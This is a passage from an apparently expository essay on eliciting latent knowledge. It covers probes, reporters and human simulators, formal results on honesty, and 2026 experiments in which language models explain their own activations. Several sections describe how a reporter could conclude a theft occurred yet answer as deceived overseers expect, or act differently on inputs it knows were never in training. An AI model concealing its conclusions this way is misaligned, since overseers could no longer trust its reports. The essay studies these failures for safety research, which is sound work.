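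GLM-4 cannot have planned what Gemma 2 would draw. Its activations presumably contain a summary of the prompt, and the probe learned from examples how that kind of summary relates to Gemma's pictures. The same explanation works when the probe predicts GLM-4's own pictures. Nedungadi and colleagues checked it on the larger GLM-4 and Gemma 2 models by splitting each layout into the average of the other seven models' layouts and the remainder. The probe explained 0.550 and 0.573 of the variation in the shared part, and 0.005 and −0.005 of the variation in the remainder. A perfect probe could have explained about 0.88 and 0.94 of the variation in the remainder, because each model's layouts differed from the average in consistent ways.

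So a reader that output "the model plans to put the sun in the top left corner" would be describing what the prompt suggests to language models in general. The description would often match the picture, but it would be wrong to call it this model's plan. The prompt-only baseline could not reveal this because it uses only individual words. A baseline that used the meaning of whole sentences might have closed much of the gap. The detailed split covers only two of the eight models, though the cross-model comparison covers all eight.

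### An answer printed in the question

Sometimes a reader can answer correctly without using the predictor's computation or doing much of its own. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) investigated whether a model that chooses between two paths also represents the path it rejects. The prompts described small networks of states with rewards at the end, and the model had to answer A or B. Sion first planned to train a probe to identify the state at the end of the rejected path.

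An audit of 300 pilot problems found that this state always corresponded to the smallest reward printed in the prompt. A program that picked the smallest number would have scored perfectly without tracing any path. Sion dropped the target before collecting activations for the study and replaced it with a state halfway along the rejected path. But a program could still find this new state by starting from the smallest reward and working backwards, so a good score would not have shown that the model had looked ahead.

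Problems came in pairs that differed in the rejected path, and the probe succeeded on a pair only if it chose correctly among six states for both problems. The probe for Gemma 4 31B succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% expected from random guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice. This is weak evidence about Gemma, because Sion later found that the probe's way of representing the six states could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt.

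A later experiment used a better design, with pairs of problems that are identical in everything a suspected shortcut uses but have different correct answers. A reader that relies on the shortcut must give the same answer to both problems in a pair, so it cannot average more than 50%. The human simulator fails for the same reason when two vaults produce identical footage. In Sion's matched problems, the choice and the representations of the candidate states stayed the same while the correct answer changed. The probe scored 52.1%, which is not distinguishable from 50%. A higher score would have ruled out only that shortcut, because the prompts still had to differ somewhere for the answer to change.

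### Unfaithful answers and concealed ones

All these tests measure whether an answer reflects the predictor. None compares the answer with the reader's own conclusions, so none measures the reporter's honesty. Li and colleagues' reader that had learned about the invented people was unfaithful when it named their favourite foods, because the predictor had no information about them. But its correct answers repeated what it had learned, and in that sense they were honest.

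Their scoring could not have exposed a reader that hid its conclusions. A reader that had learned someone's favourite food but deliberately named another would have scored zero. So would a reader that had learned nothing, or a faithful reader that reported that the predictor lacked this information. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need evidence of the reader's conclusion that doesn't depend on its answer.

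The reader would also need some reason to conceal its conclusions. In these tasks, the researchers knew the answers and could mark a false one as wrong. Nobody trained a reader on labels from a person deceived by the evidence, which is the situation that favours a human simulator. Brauer and colleagues also limit their claims to tasks where the predictor has no reason to hide its calculation, and they leave open whether their method would work on a model trained to disguise it. Nobody has yet tested whether a capable reader would draw the right conclusion about the diamond and then give the answer its labellers expect.

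## Does a reporter that reasons need its own guarantee of honesty?

A reporter that draws its own inferences seems to recreate the problem that people built it to solve. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A useful reporter must be capable, because it has to find answers in a latent state that people cannot read.
2. A capable reporter can draw its own inferences.
3. Its answers then depend on what it has concluded, and not only on what the predictor has worked out.
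4. Where people cannot check the answers, training cannot tell an honest answer from an approved one. This applies to the reporter as much as to the predictor.
5. The reporter therefore poses the same problem again. If a second reporter has to vouch for it, the argument applies to that one too, which starts a regress.

### How far the premises hold

A "capable" reporter can be one that is large or one that is good at reasoning, and a useful reporter only needs to be large. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that models low-level physics and a reporter that translates this into how many people are in a room. Each layer of description in between, such as molecules, atoms and fields, could make the translation more complicated, and they see no obvious limit to this. They admit that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. Even in this example,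 an enormous dictionary could do the translation without any reasoning.

Whether a large reporter also reasons depends on whether reasoning lowers its loss. In the example of the guard's key, the person labelling the episode writes that the guard opened the vault, so a reporter that infers this scores better than one that only lists the clues. Language models already make such inferences when they interpret activations. For example, Claude Sonnet often named the right atomic numbers even after Brauer and colleagues removed them from its list of clues. We can therefore safely assume the second premise for a reporter built from a language model.

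To be dishonest, a reporter must reach a conclusion that differs from its answer. A linear probe can be wrong or unfaithful, but it can't be dishonest, because its output is the only conclusion it reaches. A language model computes many intermediate values before it answers, and one of them could track the theft even when the model answers that no theft occurred. The argument applies only to reporters that do enough internal computation for this to happen.

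### Unfaithful, dishonest and wrong

An answer can fail in three ways. It is unfaithful if it doesn't state what the predictor's latent state contains about the question, dishonest if it contradicts what the reporter has concluded, and inaccurate if it is false. In every row of the table, the diamond is gone and the owner asks whether it is still on the pedestal.

| Case | Predictor's conclusion | Reporter's conclusion | Answer | Faithful | Honest | Accurate |
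|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | Gone | Gone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressed translation | Gone | Gone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Poor reasoning from the footage | Gone | Still there | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Extra inference | None | Gone | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressed inference | None | Gone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shared mistake | Still there | Still there | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
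| Repeated mistake | Still there | Gone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Random seed | Gone | None | Usually yes | Only by chance | Does not apply | Only by chance |

The owner hears "yes" in most of these cases and cannot tell them apart, but they need different remedies. A reporter that reasons poorly from the footage lacks the information or concepts to do better, while one that suppresses a translation already has the right answer.

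Suppressed inference, where the reporter works out that a theft occurred but hides it, is the case that would justify a separate guarantee. Someone who inspected the predictor would learn that the reporter's answer came from elsewhere, but would find no sign of the theft, because only the reporter has worked it out. A repeated mistake raises a different problem, because the reporter is faithful to the predictor but dishonest about its own conclusion. It could avoid this by giving both conclusions and saying which is whose, but when the two disagree, a plain "yes" or "no" cannot be both faithful and honest.

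The last row comes from a counterexample by ARC. The reporter uses the latent state as a random seed, a number that determines an arbitrary choice, to pick one of the worlds a person would think possible given the footage. It then describes that world. Its answers can change whenever the latent state changes, so it would pass a test for dependence on the latent state, even though it never interprets any of the variables. When the photograph looks flawless, most of the worlds a person would consider still contain the diamond.

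### An honest agent in a causal diagram

The fourth premise, about training, has a formal version. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to describe the problem. In these graphs, arrows run from causes to effects, and separate nodes represent chance events, an agent's decisions and the utility that training rewards. An arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

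They use one diagram, M\*, for the world as it is and another, Mᴬ, for the world as the agent believes it to be. Let *Y* be the variable someone asks about, *D* the agent's answer and pa(*D*) everything the agent observes when it answers. The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if, for every other possible value *ŷ*,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | pa(*D*)) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | pa(*D*)), with both probabilities taken from Mᴬ.

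In words, an honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who must rely on linesmen for offside calls. One referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. Another wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, and disallows a good goal that they had reported correctly. Both referees are honest but not truthful, because the first lacks information and the second has a bad model of the world. They prove that, under some technical conditions, an agent with enough information and a good enough model is honest exactly when it is truthful.

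They then add an evaluator who marks each answer by comparing it with the evaluator's own best guess. An agent is robustly capable if it answers in the way that earns the most reward under every relevant change in the environment. Two results follow:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own.
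- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. This holds as long as the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training data.

The proof of the second result uses the same reasoning as the comparison of the direct translator with the human simulator. As long as the evaluator is always right, a reporter earns the same score for telling the truth as for matching the evaluator's beliefs.

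The result depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Given that assumption, the developers unsurprisingly cannot be certain of getting the honest one. The result doesn't establish how often training would go wrong, and it doesn't cover a strategy that inspects the agent's computation or has a known tendency to favour honest agents. It does show that better marking during training cannot guarantee honesty by itself.

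Rewarding the reporter for honesty would not guarantee its honesty either. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the seller hands over the object. But the owner of the SmartVault needs honest answers from the reporter after training, when no reward depends on them.

The results also apply to a reporter, because they cover systems that only answer questions and are not agents in the everyday sense. If pa(*D*) is the question and the predictor's latent state, and Mᴬ is the reporter's own model of the world, then the definition describes the reporter's honesty. It does not require faithfulness, because the predictor's conclusions are only evidence that the reporter may weigh and overrule.

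However, the definition cannot be used to determine who drew a conclusion. Friedl and colleagues assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model, so anything that follows from the model counts as something the agent believes. A predictor whose model contained K, V and the facts about guards and keys would count as already believing that the guard opened the vault, even if it had never combined them. Own inference therefore cannot occur under this assumption. They also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the translation problem that Christiano and colleagues studied. The risk of simulating the evaluator remains even in this easier setting.

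### Are extra conclusions a problem?

An owner might welcome a reporter that does more than translate. If the predictor missed the theft but the reporter inferred it, the owner can still reject the plan, and it hardly matters which component detected the theft.

How reliable a reporter's own conclusions are depends on how it learned to reason. People can label only the questions they can answer, so training on their labels rewards a reporter for reasoning roughly as well as people do. It gets no practice on harder questions, and a sincere attempt to answer those would not make up for the missing ability. The predictor learns from sensor readings, which nobody has to label, so human judgement doesn't limit what it can learn. A reporter that works everything out for itself gives up that advantage. It may do well on questions that people could have answered anyway and fail on the ones they needed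 help with.

This argument is convincing for a reporter that learns only from labels. It is less convincing for one that starts as a pretrained language model, because much of its ability comes from predicting text rather than from people's answers about vaults. Its extra conclusions might be good even where people cannot follow them.

But then the reporter is a second predictor with its own latent knowledge. The better its conclusions are, the more the owner would want to hear them, and the more it would matter if the reporter gave answers that contradicted them. So the objection is strongest for the reporters that most need an honesty guarantee.

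### Dishonest answers without a motive

The suppressed cases in the table can occur even if the reporter has no aim to deceive, and a component that only answers questions has no obvious reason to have one. Training can produce a human simulator, which has no such aim either, because the simulator's answers fit the labels.

Strictly speaking, a simple human simulator isn't dishonest. It reaches a conclusion only about the observer, not the diamond, so its answer doesn't contradict anything it has concluded. It is still unfaithful, and its answer is inaccurate when the observer is wrong.

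A more capable simulator could be dishonest without any intention to deceive. Suppose the thief has covered the camera with a fake screen that may rip before the footage ends, and the reporter has to predict whether the observer will notice. One good method is to work out what happened in the room, then which traces reached the camera, and finally what a person would make of them. If the screen stays whole, the reporter concludes in the first step that the diamond is gone and in the last that a person would say it is still there. It then answers that the diamond is still there, although this contradicts its own first conclusion.

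Labels from deceived observers would reward this reporter. Correct labels on easy cases would not penalise it, because the first and last stages agree whenever the observer is right. Greater ability therefore changes how the reporter fails. A weak simulator never detects the theft, while a strong one may detect it because doing so helps predict the observer's belief.

A reporter that had goals would bring a further risk. Christiano and colleagues note that a sufficiently powerful model would probably know whether an input could have appeared in training. If it answered well only to get a low loss, it might behave very differently on inputs that could not have appeared. The argument for a guarantee does not depend on this risk, because the simulator with the fake screen is already an example of dishonesty.

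### What the formal goal covers

It may seem unnecessary to ask for a second guarantee, because the formal problem statement by Christiano and colleagues already covers the predictor and the reporter together. The statement starts with an ordinary model M, a loss function ℒ and a training procedure that finds good parameters for M. A solution has to supply a modified model M⁺ and a modified way of training it. M⁺ takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs as M, and can then answer a question *Q* in natural language. It must meet four requirements:

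- Training M⁺ takes a similar amount of computation to training M.
- M⁺ runs in a similar time to M.
- When nobody asks a question, M⁺ has a similar loss to M.
- When someone asks *Q*, M⁺ does not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer A′.

The last requirement applies to the whole of M⁺, and the reporter is part of M⁺. A reporter that concluded the diamond was gone and answered "yes" would violate it, even if the predictor had never considered the diamond. So the problem statement needs no extra clause about the reporter, and nobody has to work out which component drew a conclusion before calling the answer a failure.

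This settles what a solution must achieve, but not how to achieve it. The people training M⁺ can still mark only its answers, and the results of Friedl and colleagues apply to M⁺ just as they would to a reporter on its own. Describing the two networks as one model doesn't make the reporter's conclusions easier to read, either. A method would fall short if it made M⁺ report everything the predictor had worked out but not what the reporter had added.

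The informal signs of knowledge also fit the predictor better than the reporter. One sign is that the fact matters to the loss ℒ, which for the SmartVault is the loss from forecasting footage. A conclusion that the reporter draws only to answer a question may not affect any forecast. It could still count as knowledge, because the signs are not necessary conditions. It would be natural to include the loss from answering questions in ℒ, but the signs as stated do not determine whether such conclusions are knowledge.

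The goal also doesn't fully resolve disagreements inside M⁺. In the repeated-mistake case, the predictor represents the diamond as still on its pedestal, but the reporter has concluded that it is gone. If the reporter used everything the predictor had and noticed an error, it seems fair to say that M⁺ knows "yes" is the worse answer. If the reporter reasoned badly, the predictor may be more reliable. Even if we call the two one model, we still have to judge case by case which of them to trust.

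### When reasoning creates a new problem

Christiano and colleagues do not think reasoning in itself calls for a new technique. They consider a system that makes deductions in propositional logic, where fixed rules combine whole statements. For example, it deduces "the lock opened" from "someone used the key" and "if someone used the key, the lock opened". They see such a step as similar to an update in a Bayes net. A direct translator that understood the system's statements could also translate the ones it deduces. They expect this to hold even if the system uses learned shortcuts to choose its next deduction, but they would want to check this after solving simpler cases.

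If they are right, a reporter that combines K and V by a fixed rule raises no new kind of difficulty. Its conclusion is one more variable in M⁺, with a meaning that stays the same from night to night. Whatever method made the predictor's variables readable should work on this one too. Nobody has such a method for the worst case, but if one existed, an inference would not have to start a regress.

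The difficulty returns when a model learns new models inside itself. Suppose that for each input, the predictor works out what kinds of objects are in the room and then trains a small model to simulate how they interact. The inner model may have latent knowledge, and its variables may mean something different each time, so the outer reporter cannot interpret them the same way for every input. It has to learn a new inner reporter each time.

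The outer reporter could do this by properly solving the elicitation problem on the inner model and using the inner reporter's answers. Or it could train an inner reporter to answer as a person would, which Christiano and colleagues call a meta-human-simulator. ELK researchers choose a careful method because they want to know what the model knows. Training selects the outer reporter only for low loss, so nothing comparable pushes it toward a careful method.

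The extra computation might be manageable. A predictor that trains an inner model already solves a learning problem for each input, and if elicitation adds little to the computation needed for learning, it should add little here too. Human effort is harder to provide. If the method relies on people to label answers, the reporter would have to use what it has learned about people instead, because there are no people inside the computation.

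In another version, the predictor uses an inner model to decide what to write on a scratchpad. What it writes might carry out an algorithm that builds up knowledge of its own. Knowledge would then have to be elicited from both the inner model and the algorithm, so one elicitation problem becomes two smaller ones. At the extreme, the system might design and run an AI quite unlike today's neural networks. Christiano and colleagues would leave that case to future people and AI systems. They sketch some responses to the milder cases but say they have very little idea how hard the problem will turn out to be.

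These cases suggest that the numbered argument proves too much. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that every predictor they discuss performs a kind of optimisation during inference. They worry specifically about optimisation that requires solving ELK again, presumably because it involves learning new models that may be opaque. A reporter starts the regress if it brings or creates a new opaque model, not merely by reasoning.

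A pretrained language model used as a reporter meets that condition, even though engineers added it and the predictor did not create it. Its concepts come from its own training, so a method for reading the predictor's variables is not guaranteed to read the reporter's unless someone applies it to both. It is less clear whether a reporter trained from scratch on the predictor's latent state meets the condition, because it becomes a new model of the world only to the extent that modelling the world helps it match the labels.

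### Does the regress end?

Even if each reporter needs another to guarantee its honesty, the series could end at one that people can check directly. Whether it does depends on how much smaller each reporter is than the one it checks. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose the predictor has 10¹² parameters, and people can establish that a network of up to 10⁶ parameters is honest. The first reporter reads the predictor. The second reads the first and reports whether the first reporter's answers match its conclusions, and so on. If each reporter has a fraction *r* of the parameters of the network it reads, the *n*th reporter has *r*ⁿ × 10¹² parameters. The chain reaches the trusted size when *r*ⁿ is at most 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that each step has an independent 95% chance of working, and that the chain works only if every step does.

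| Size of each reporter relative to the network it reads | Steps to reach the trusted size | Size of all reporters together, relative to the predictor | Chance that every step works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10% | 6 | 11% | 74% |
| 50% | 20 | 100% | 36% |
| 90% | 132 | 900% | 0.1% |
| 100% or more | Never | No limit | None |

The regress ends in every row but the last, but that alone is not enough. At 50%, the reporters together are as large as the predictor, which would make it hard to meet the requirement that M⁺ take about as much compute to train and run as M. The steps would also have to be reliable. For a chain of 20 steps to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.5% of the time.

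The assumption of independence also matters, because reporters trained by the same method might well fail together. If they always did, a chain of any length would work 95% of the time, but the extra reporters couldn't catch one another's failures. If failures are independent, splitting problems makes a chain less reliable. If each step produced two new problems, as in the scratchpad case, a chain of two steps would need six reporters, and all six would work about 74% of the time. Twenty steps would need more than two million reporters.

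It's hard to say which row is realistic. A direct translator's complexity may grow without limit as predictors grow and still remain small relative to theirs, as it would if it were always 0.1% of the predictor's. The translator also arguably need not be much more complex than the predictor. If the predictor's only knowledge is what it uses to lower its loss, the reporter has to deal only with the parts of the predictor that lower the loss and with the human concepts it translates into.

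That argument is less reassuring for a chain than for a single reporter, because it allows a reporter as large as the predictor, and the part that describes human concepts does not shrink from one step to the next. If that part has size *H*, and each reporter needs *r* times the size of the network it reads, plus *H*, then the sizes approach *H*/(1 − *r*) and never fall below *H*. With *r* at 0.1% and *H* at 10⁸ parameters, the first reporter has 1.1 × 10⁹ parameters and the second about 1.01 × 10⁸. Later ones stay just above 10⁸, a hundred times the trusted size. A later reporter might need fewer human concepts because it answers a narrower question, but it must still recognise a conclusion about a diamond to judge whether the first reporter has concluded that the diamond is gone.

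The ratio could also exceed 100%. Christiano and colleagues say the worst cases for ELK are those in which identifying human concepts inside the predictor is more complex than the predictor itself. An appendix shows how this could happen in the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes at each step under three short rules. The predictor has the rules, while people see only the number of live cells in large squares of the grid. They talk about objects they have noticed, such as one that adds 13 to the count and moves in a straight line at speed 2.

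To find such an object, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up. If people's objects consisted of larger patterns, the translator would have to store more, while the rules would stay the same. However, the predictor also has to represent which starting positions are likely, and that could be complicated too.

However large this translator becomes, it only compares cells with stored patterns and adds up probabilities. It learns no new model and has no conclusions to suppress. A reporter's size is therefore a poor guide to where the regress ends. The regress could end at a reporter larger than the predictor, if people could show that the reporter was only a dictionary, and it could continue past a small reporter that learns new models as it works. Both kinds can give the same answers to every labeled question, so people would need evidence from inside the reporter to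 tell which kind they had.

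## Does it help if the reporter shares weights with the predictor?

Building the reporter out of the predictor seems to answer the objection that a capable reporter is a second model, but how well it does so depends on what the two share. A network's weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay the same across inputs, but it computes a new latent state for each one. Two networks with identical weights can therefore reach different conclusions about the same theft if their inputs differ.

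### What the two can share

In the basic design from Christiano and colleagues, the reporter is an output head added to the predictor. The shared trunk, which infers what is happening in the vault, runs once. One head turns the result into footage, and the reporter turns it into answers.

Researchers who study language models more often train a copy of the model. They record activations from the original, feed them to the copy, and train the copy to answer questions about them. The copy starts with the original's weights but runs separately. Training may change all of its weights, or leave them fixed and learn a small correction to them, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

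Someone can also ask the predictor about itself. If they ask a language model why it gave an answer, the model replies using the same weights that produced the answer. It can use internal values stored from the earlier text, but each word of the reply takes new computation.

| Arrangement | Shared weights | Shared computation on this input | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output head | The trunk | Everything the trunk computes | The head's weights and whatever it computes |
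| Copy that reads activations | All of them when its training starts | Only the activations it receives | The changes made in training and a complete second run |
| Same model asked about itself | All of them | The values stored from the earlier text | The computation that produces the reply |

In the example of the guard's key, the predictor's weights may well encode that guards carry their own keys. If a copy of the predictor names the guard, it uses the same general knowledge, but its conclusion about this night is still its own inference.

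### The case for sharing

A reporter that is an exact copy of the predictor knows nothing the predictor doesn't. In the experiments with invented people, a reporter named favourite foods that it had learned but the predictor had not. A copy can't make that mistake unless it learns something new, and training it to answer questions about activations doesn't have to teach it much about the world.

A copy also begins with the predictor's representations. A reporter from another model family has to learn which pattern of activations stands for a diamond, while a copy already uses that pattern or a similar one. This also matters for the regress, because a method for reading the predictor's variables would be more likely to work on a copy than on an unrelated model.

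An output head also stays within the formal goal's limit on extra computation, while a copy requires another run of a full-sized network for each question.

However, sharing weights makes a reporter harder to test. If a reporter that shares the predictor's weights fills a gap from general knowledge, the predictor has the same knowledge, so testers can't tell from the answer which of them used it.

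### The predictor already contains people

A predictor of vault footage has to model the people in it as well as the diamond. If the owner is on camera, the forecast for the next hour depends on whether the owner will call the police, which depends on what the owner believes. The shared trunk may therefore have one variable for whether the diamond is on its pedestal and another for whether the owner thinks it is, and a reporter head trained on the owner's labels could read either one.

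The main argument against sharing weights is that it makes a human simulator easier to learn. A separate simulator needs its own parameters to model how people reason, while one attached to the predictor only has to find the machinery the predictor already uses for this. Christiano and colleagues make this argument in an appendix on weight sharing, and they consider such reuse almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together.

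They would normally welcome a reporter that learns from fewer labels, but not if it does so by sharing parameters with the predictor, because the shared parameters may be what makes imitation easy to learn.

Keeping the networks separate would not solve the problem either. In the hardest cases, a human simulator that learns about people from scratch is still simpler than a direct translator, so training could still favour it. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the separate simulator as the harder problem and discuss the shared one only briefly. They prefer to avoid techniques that work only when the reporter reuses the predictor's model of people.

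One might also expect sharing weights to help because the predictor models people. To predict what people say, it must encode a good deal about how their words relate to the world, and an honest reporter could use this information too. One proposal tries to exploit such overlaps by rewarding a reporter that can be used to shorten the description of the predictor. For example, if the reporter already specifies how people use "diamond", the description of the predictor need not repeat it.

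A little algebra shows why Christiano and colleagues expect no gain. Let *T* be the size of the direct translator and *S* the size of the human simulator, with *S* smaller than *T*. Both fully specify how a person answers questions, so both shorten the description of the people in the predictor by the same amount, *h*. Let *t* and *s* be what each saves on the rest of the predictor. Training favours the translator only if

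*T* − *h* − *t* < *S* − *h* − *s*, which is the same as *t* − *s* > *T* − *S*.

The term *h* cancels, so the translator has to make up for its extra size by saving more on the parts of the predictor that have nothing to do with people, as it would if the predictor contained no people. Christiano and colleagues expect other ways of exploiting weight sharing to end up "treading water" in the same way, but they do not prove this for every method.

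### Two heads on one world model

Christiano had already tried to use the overlap to favor the honest reporter in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He imagines a model that watches a few days of video and answers questions such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" People who have seen what happened next supply the training answers.

The model has one world model and two heads. The intended head is a direct translator, and the instrumental head is a human simulator with access to everything the model has worked out. If the world model predicts that someone will blackmail Alice and hide it well, only the intended head reports the blackmail.

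Hubinger (2021) wrote this out as a short program in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The model derives some basic statements from the input, deduces further statements from them, and passes the results to a head. The honest head turns the question into a logical statement and checks whether the model has deduced it. The mimicry head treats the question only as a string of characters, finds the deduced statement about how a human would respond to that string, and quotes the response.

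The mimicry head is therefore much simpler to specify. Hubinger considers whether sharing weights offsets this advantage, since a world model that contains people also contains a lot about language. He thinks it very plausibly does, but describes two cases where it might not. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, it offers no easy way to read off what their words mean. If it represents how people reason in words, it also includes their biases, and the simplest way to reuse their language would copy their mistakes too, so the "honest" head would answer just like the mimicry head.

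Christiano's remedy is to let the honest head pay for itself. Split the parameters into two groups. The first, θ₁, contains both heads and a world model with a gap where the people should be. The second, θ₂, fills the gap with a model of people. The prior (the preference among models before any data) then admits only those θ₂ for which the two heads agree on the training questions. By the definition of conditional probability, for any θ₂ that passes,

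P(θ₂ | θ₁, agreement) = P(θ₂ | θ₁) / P(agreement | θ₁).

A model's complexity in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. The rule divides that probability by P(agreement | θ₁), which lowers the complexity by −log₂ P(agreement | θ₁) bits. If only one model of people in 2³⁰⁰ would make the heads agree, the reduction is 300 bits. The honest head already specifies what words mean, so that information adds nothing to the complexity of the model of people.

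The following sizes, in bits, are invented for illustration.

| Part | Mimicry | Honest, without the rule | Honest, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| World apart from people | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Model of people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest head | None | 300 | 300 |
| Mimicry head | 10 | None | 10 |
| Refund | 0 | None | −300 |
| Total | 11,010 | 11,300 | 11,010 |

A model with two mimicry heads gets no reduction in its complexity penalty, because its heads agree however it represents people. So at best the rule produces a tie between honesty and imitation. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano says that this step is meant to remove the bias towards imitation, and that something else has to create a bias towards honesty. For that he proposes a more careful labelling process that can answer harder questions. A head that had learned to imitate the simpler process would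 get some of those questions wrong.

Even the tie is fragile. Hubinger shows that a dishonest model can use the same rule to lower its own total. It puts its whole world model into θ₂, answers by mimicry, and uses the agreement condition to require that its deductions be consistent. If that requirement saves 2,000 bits, the model's total falls to about 9,010. An honest model can add the same requirement, but consistency may already determine part of how people use language. Any bits shared by the honest model's two requirements are subtracted only once, so its total is higher than the dishonest model's by that amount.

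Another attack makes the condition require that one part of each training input follow from another, which earns a refund for knowing the training data. Hubinger's main answer is to require agreement on all possible inputs instead of only those in the data. The condition then needs an exception for inputs that the people in the model could not be expected to understand. That exception lets in what he calls humans with rocks for brains, who understand nothing and so satisfy the condition automatically. If such a human takes 20 bits to describe, at least one θ₂ in about 2²⁰ meets the condition, so the refund cannot exceed about 20 bits. In the table, the honest model would be back at 11,290. Hubinger considers this basically fatal to that version of the proposal.

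Training the heads together carries a different risk, because it can change the world model they share. The two heads could be made to agree by making the modelled world so simple that every question has a simple answer. Christiano suggests holding the intended head fixed when adjusting the model for agreement, which removes the incentive to simplify it. He also warned at the outset that few of the essay's specific proposals were likely to last. Their difficulties are still informative, because the reporter here has the best possible access to the predictor and training still doesn't favour the honest head.

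### Do models explain themselves better than other models do?

Experiments on language models can measure how much access to the predictor a reporter gains by sharing its weights. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to explain the internals of one target model. The target stayed fixed and each explainer was a separate network, so the "self-explainer" is a copy of the target that was then trained to explain it. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes how the explainer behaves.

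The main experiment concerned features, which are directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that respond to particular kinds of text. A direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might get the description "city names". The explainer received each direction as if it were a word and had to describe it. Existing interpretability tools supplied the training labels.

The table gives scores out of 100. In the first column of scores, a language model judged how close each description was to the label for a feature left out of training. For the other columns, the explainers described whole activations, or differences between two activations, although they had trained only on features. A simulator predicted from each description where the direction would be active, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and the direction's actual activity.

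| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mapping learned from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mapping trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

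The copy beat Qwen by 6 points on new features and by almost 29 on whole activations. This is the best evidence here for sharing weights, since the advantage is largest where the task differs most from training. Counting only the best of five attempts, an untrained copy of Llama scored 43.3 on whole activations, twice the trained Qwen's score.

But Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, did as well as the copy on all three measures. The 70B model improved greatly when Li, Guo and colleagues first trained a mapping from the target's activations to its own. They suggest that an explainer's performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are. An explainer evidently doesn't need to be a copy of the target, and sharing weights is one way to make sure that the activations are compatible.

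Compatible activations also reduce the amount of labelled data needed. With 0.8% of the training data, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own final scores, which were lower. Christiano and colleagues did not want shared parameters to produce this kind of fast learning. It did no visible harm in this experiment because the labels described the target itself, so the explainer had no incentive to model a mistaken observer.

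The labels contained errors. The simulator scored 43.3 with the original labels for the new features and 45.1 with the copy's descriptions. Copying every labelling error would not have produced this result, so the copy seems to have learned something better than its labels. That is mildly encouraging, but these errors were fairly haphazard, whereas an owner deceived by a good photograph makes a consistent mistake that a reporter can learn to predict.

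### Reading the activations or running the model again

Li, Guo and colleagues also asked explainers to predict the results of interventions on Qwen3 8B. In one task, they ran Qwen on an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from a sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether Qwen's next word would change, and to what. In the other task, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict whether and how the answer would change without the hint.

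| Explainer of Qwen3 8B | Replaced activations, exactly right | Removed hint, exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model had exactly the target's weights and was nearly always wrong. On the hint questions, it predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, though removing the hint changed the answer about half the time. The shared weights gave it everything it needed to do well, but it did well only after training rewarded correct explanations.

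The trained copy's 25-point lead on the hint questions may come from answering the questions itself rather than from looking inside the target. To predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, a copy of Qwen can ignore the hint and answer the question. It has the same knowledge as the target and will tend to make the same mistakes, while Llama has different knowledge and makes different mistakes. The scores are consistent with either this explanation or the copy reading a conclusion stored in the target, which suggests that an owner should be careful with the phrase "privileged access", Li, Guo and colleagues' term for the copy's advantage.

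### A small advantage that training can replace

If shared weights help because they make activations compatible, an unrelated model should catch up with enough training. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests this with adapters, small networks that convert one model's activations into inputs for another model, the reader. The adapter first trains on about 469,000 passages, learning to let the reader reconstruct the original text from an activation. The adapter and a LoRA correction to the reader then train on about 951,000 questions and answers.

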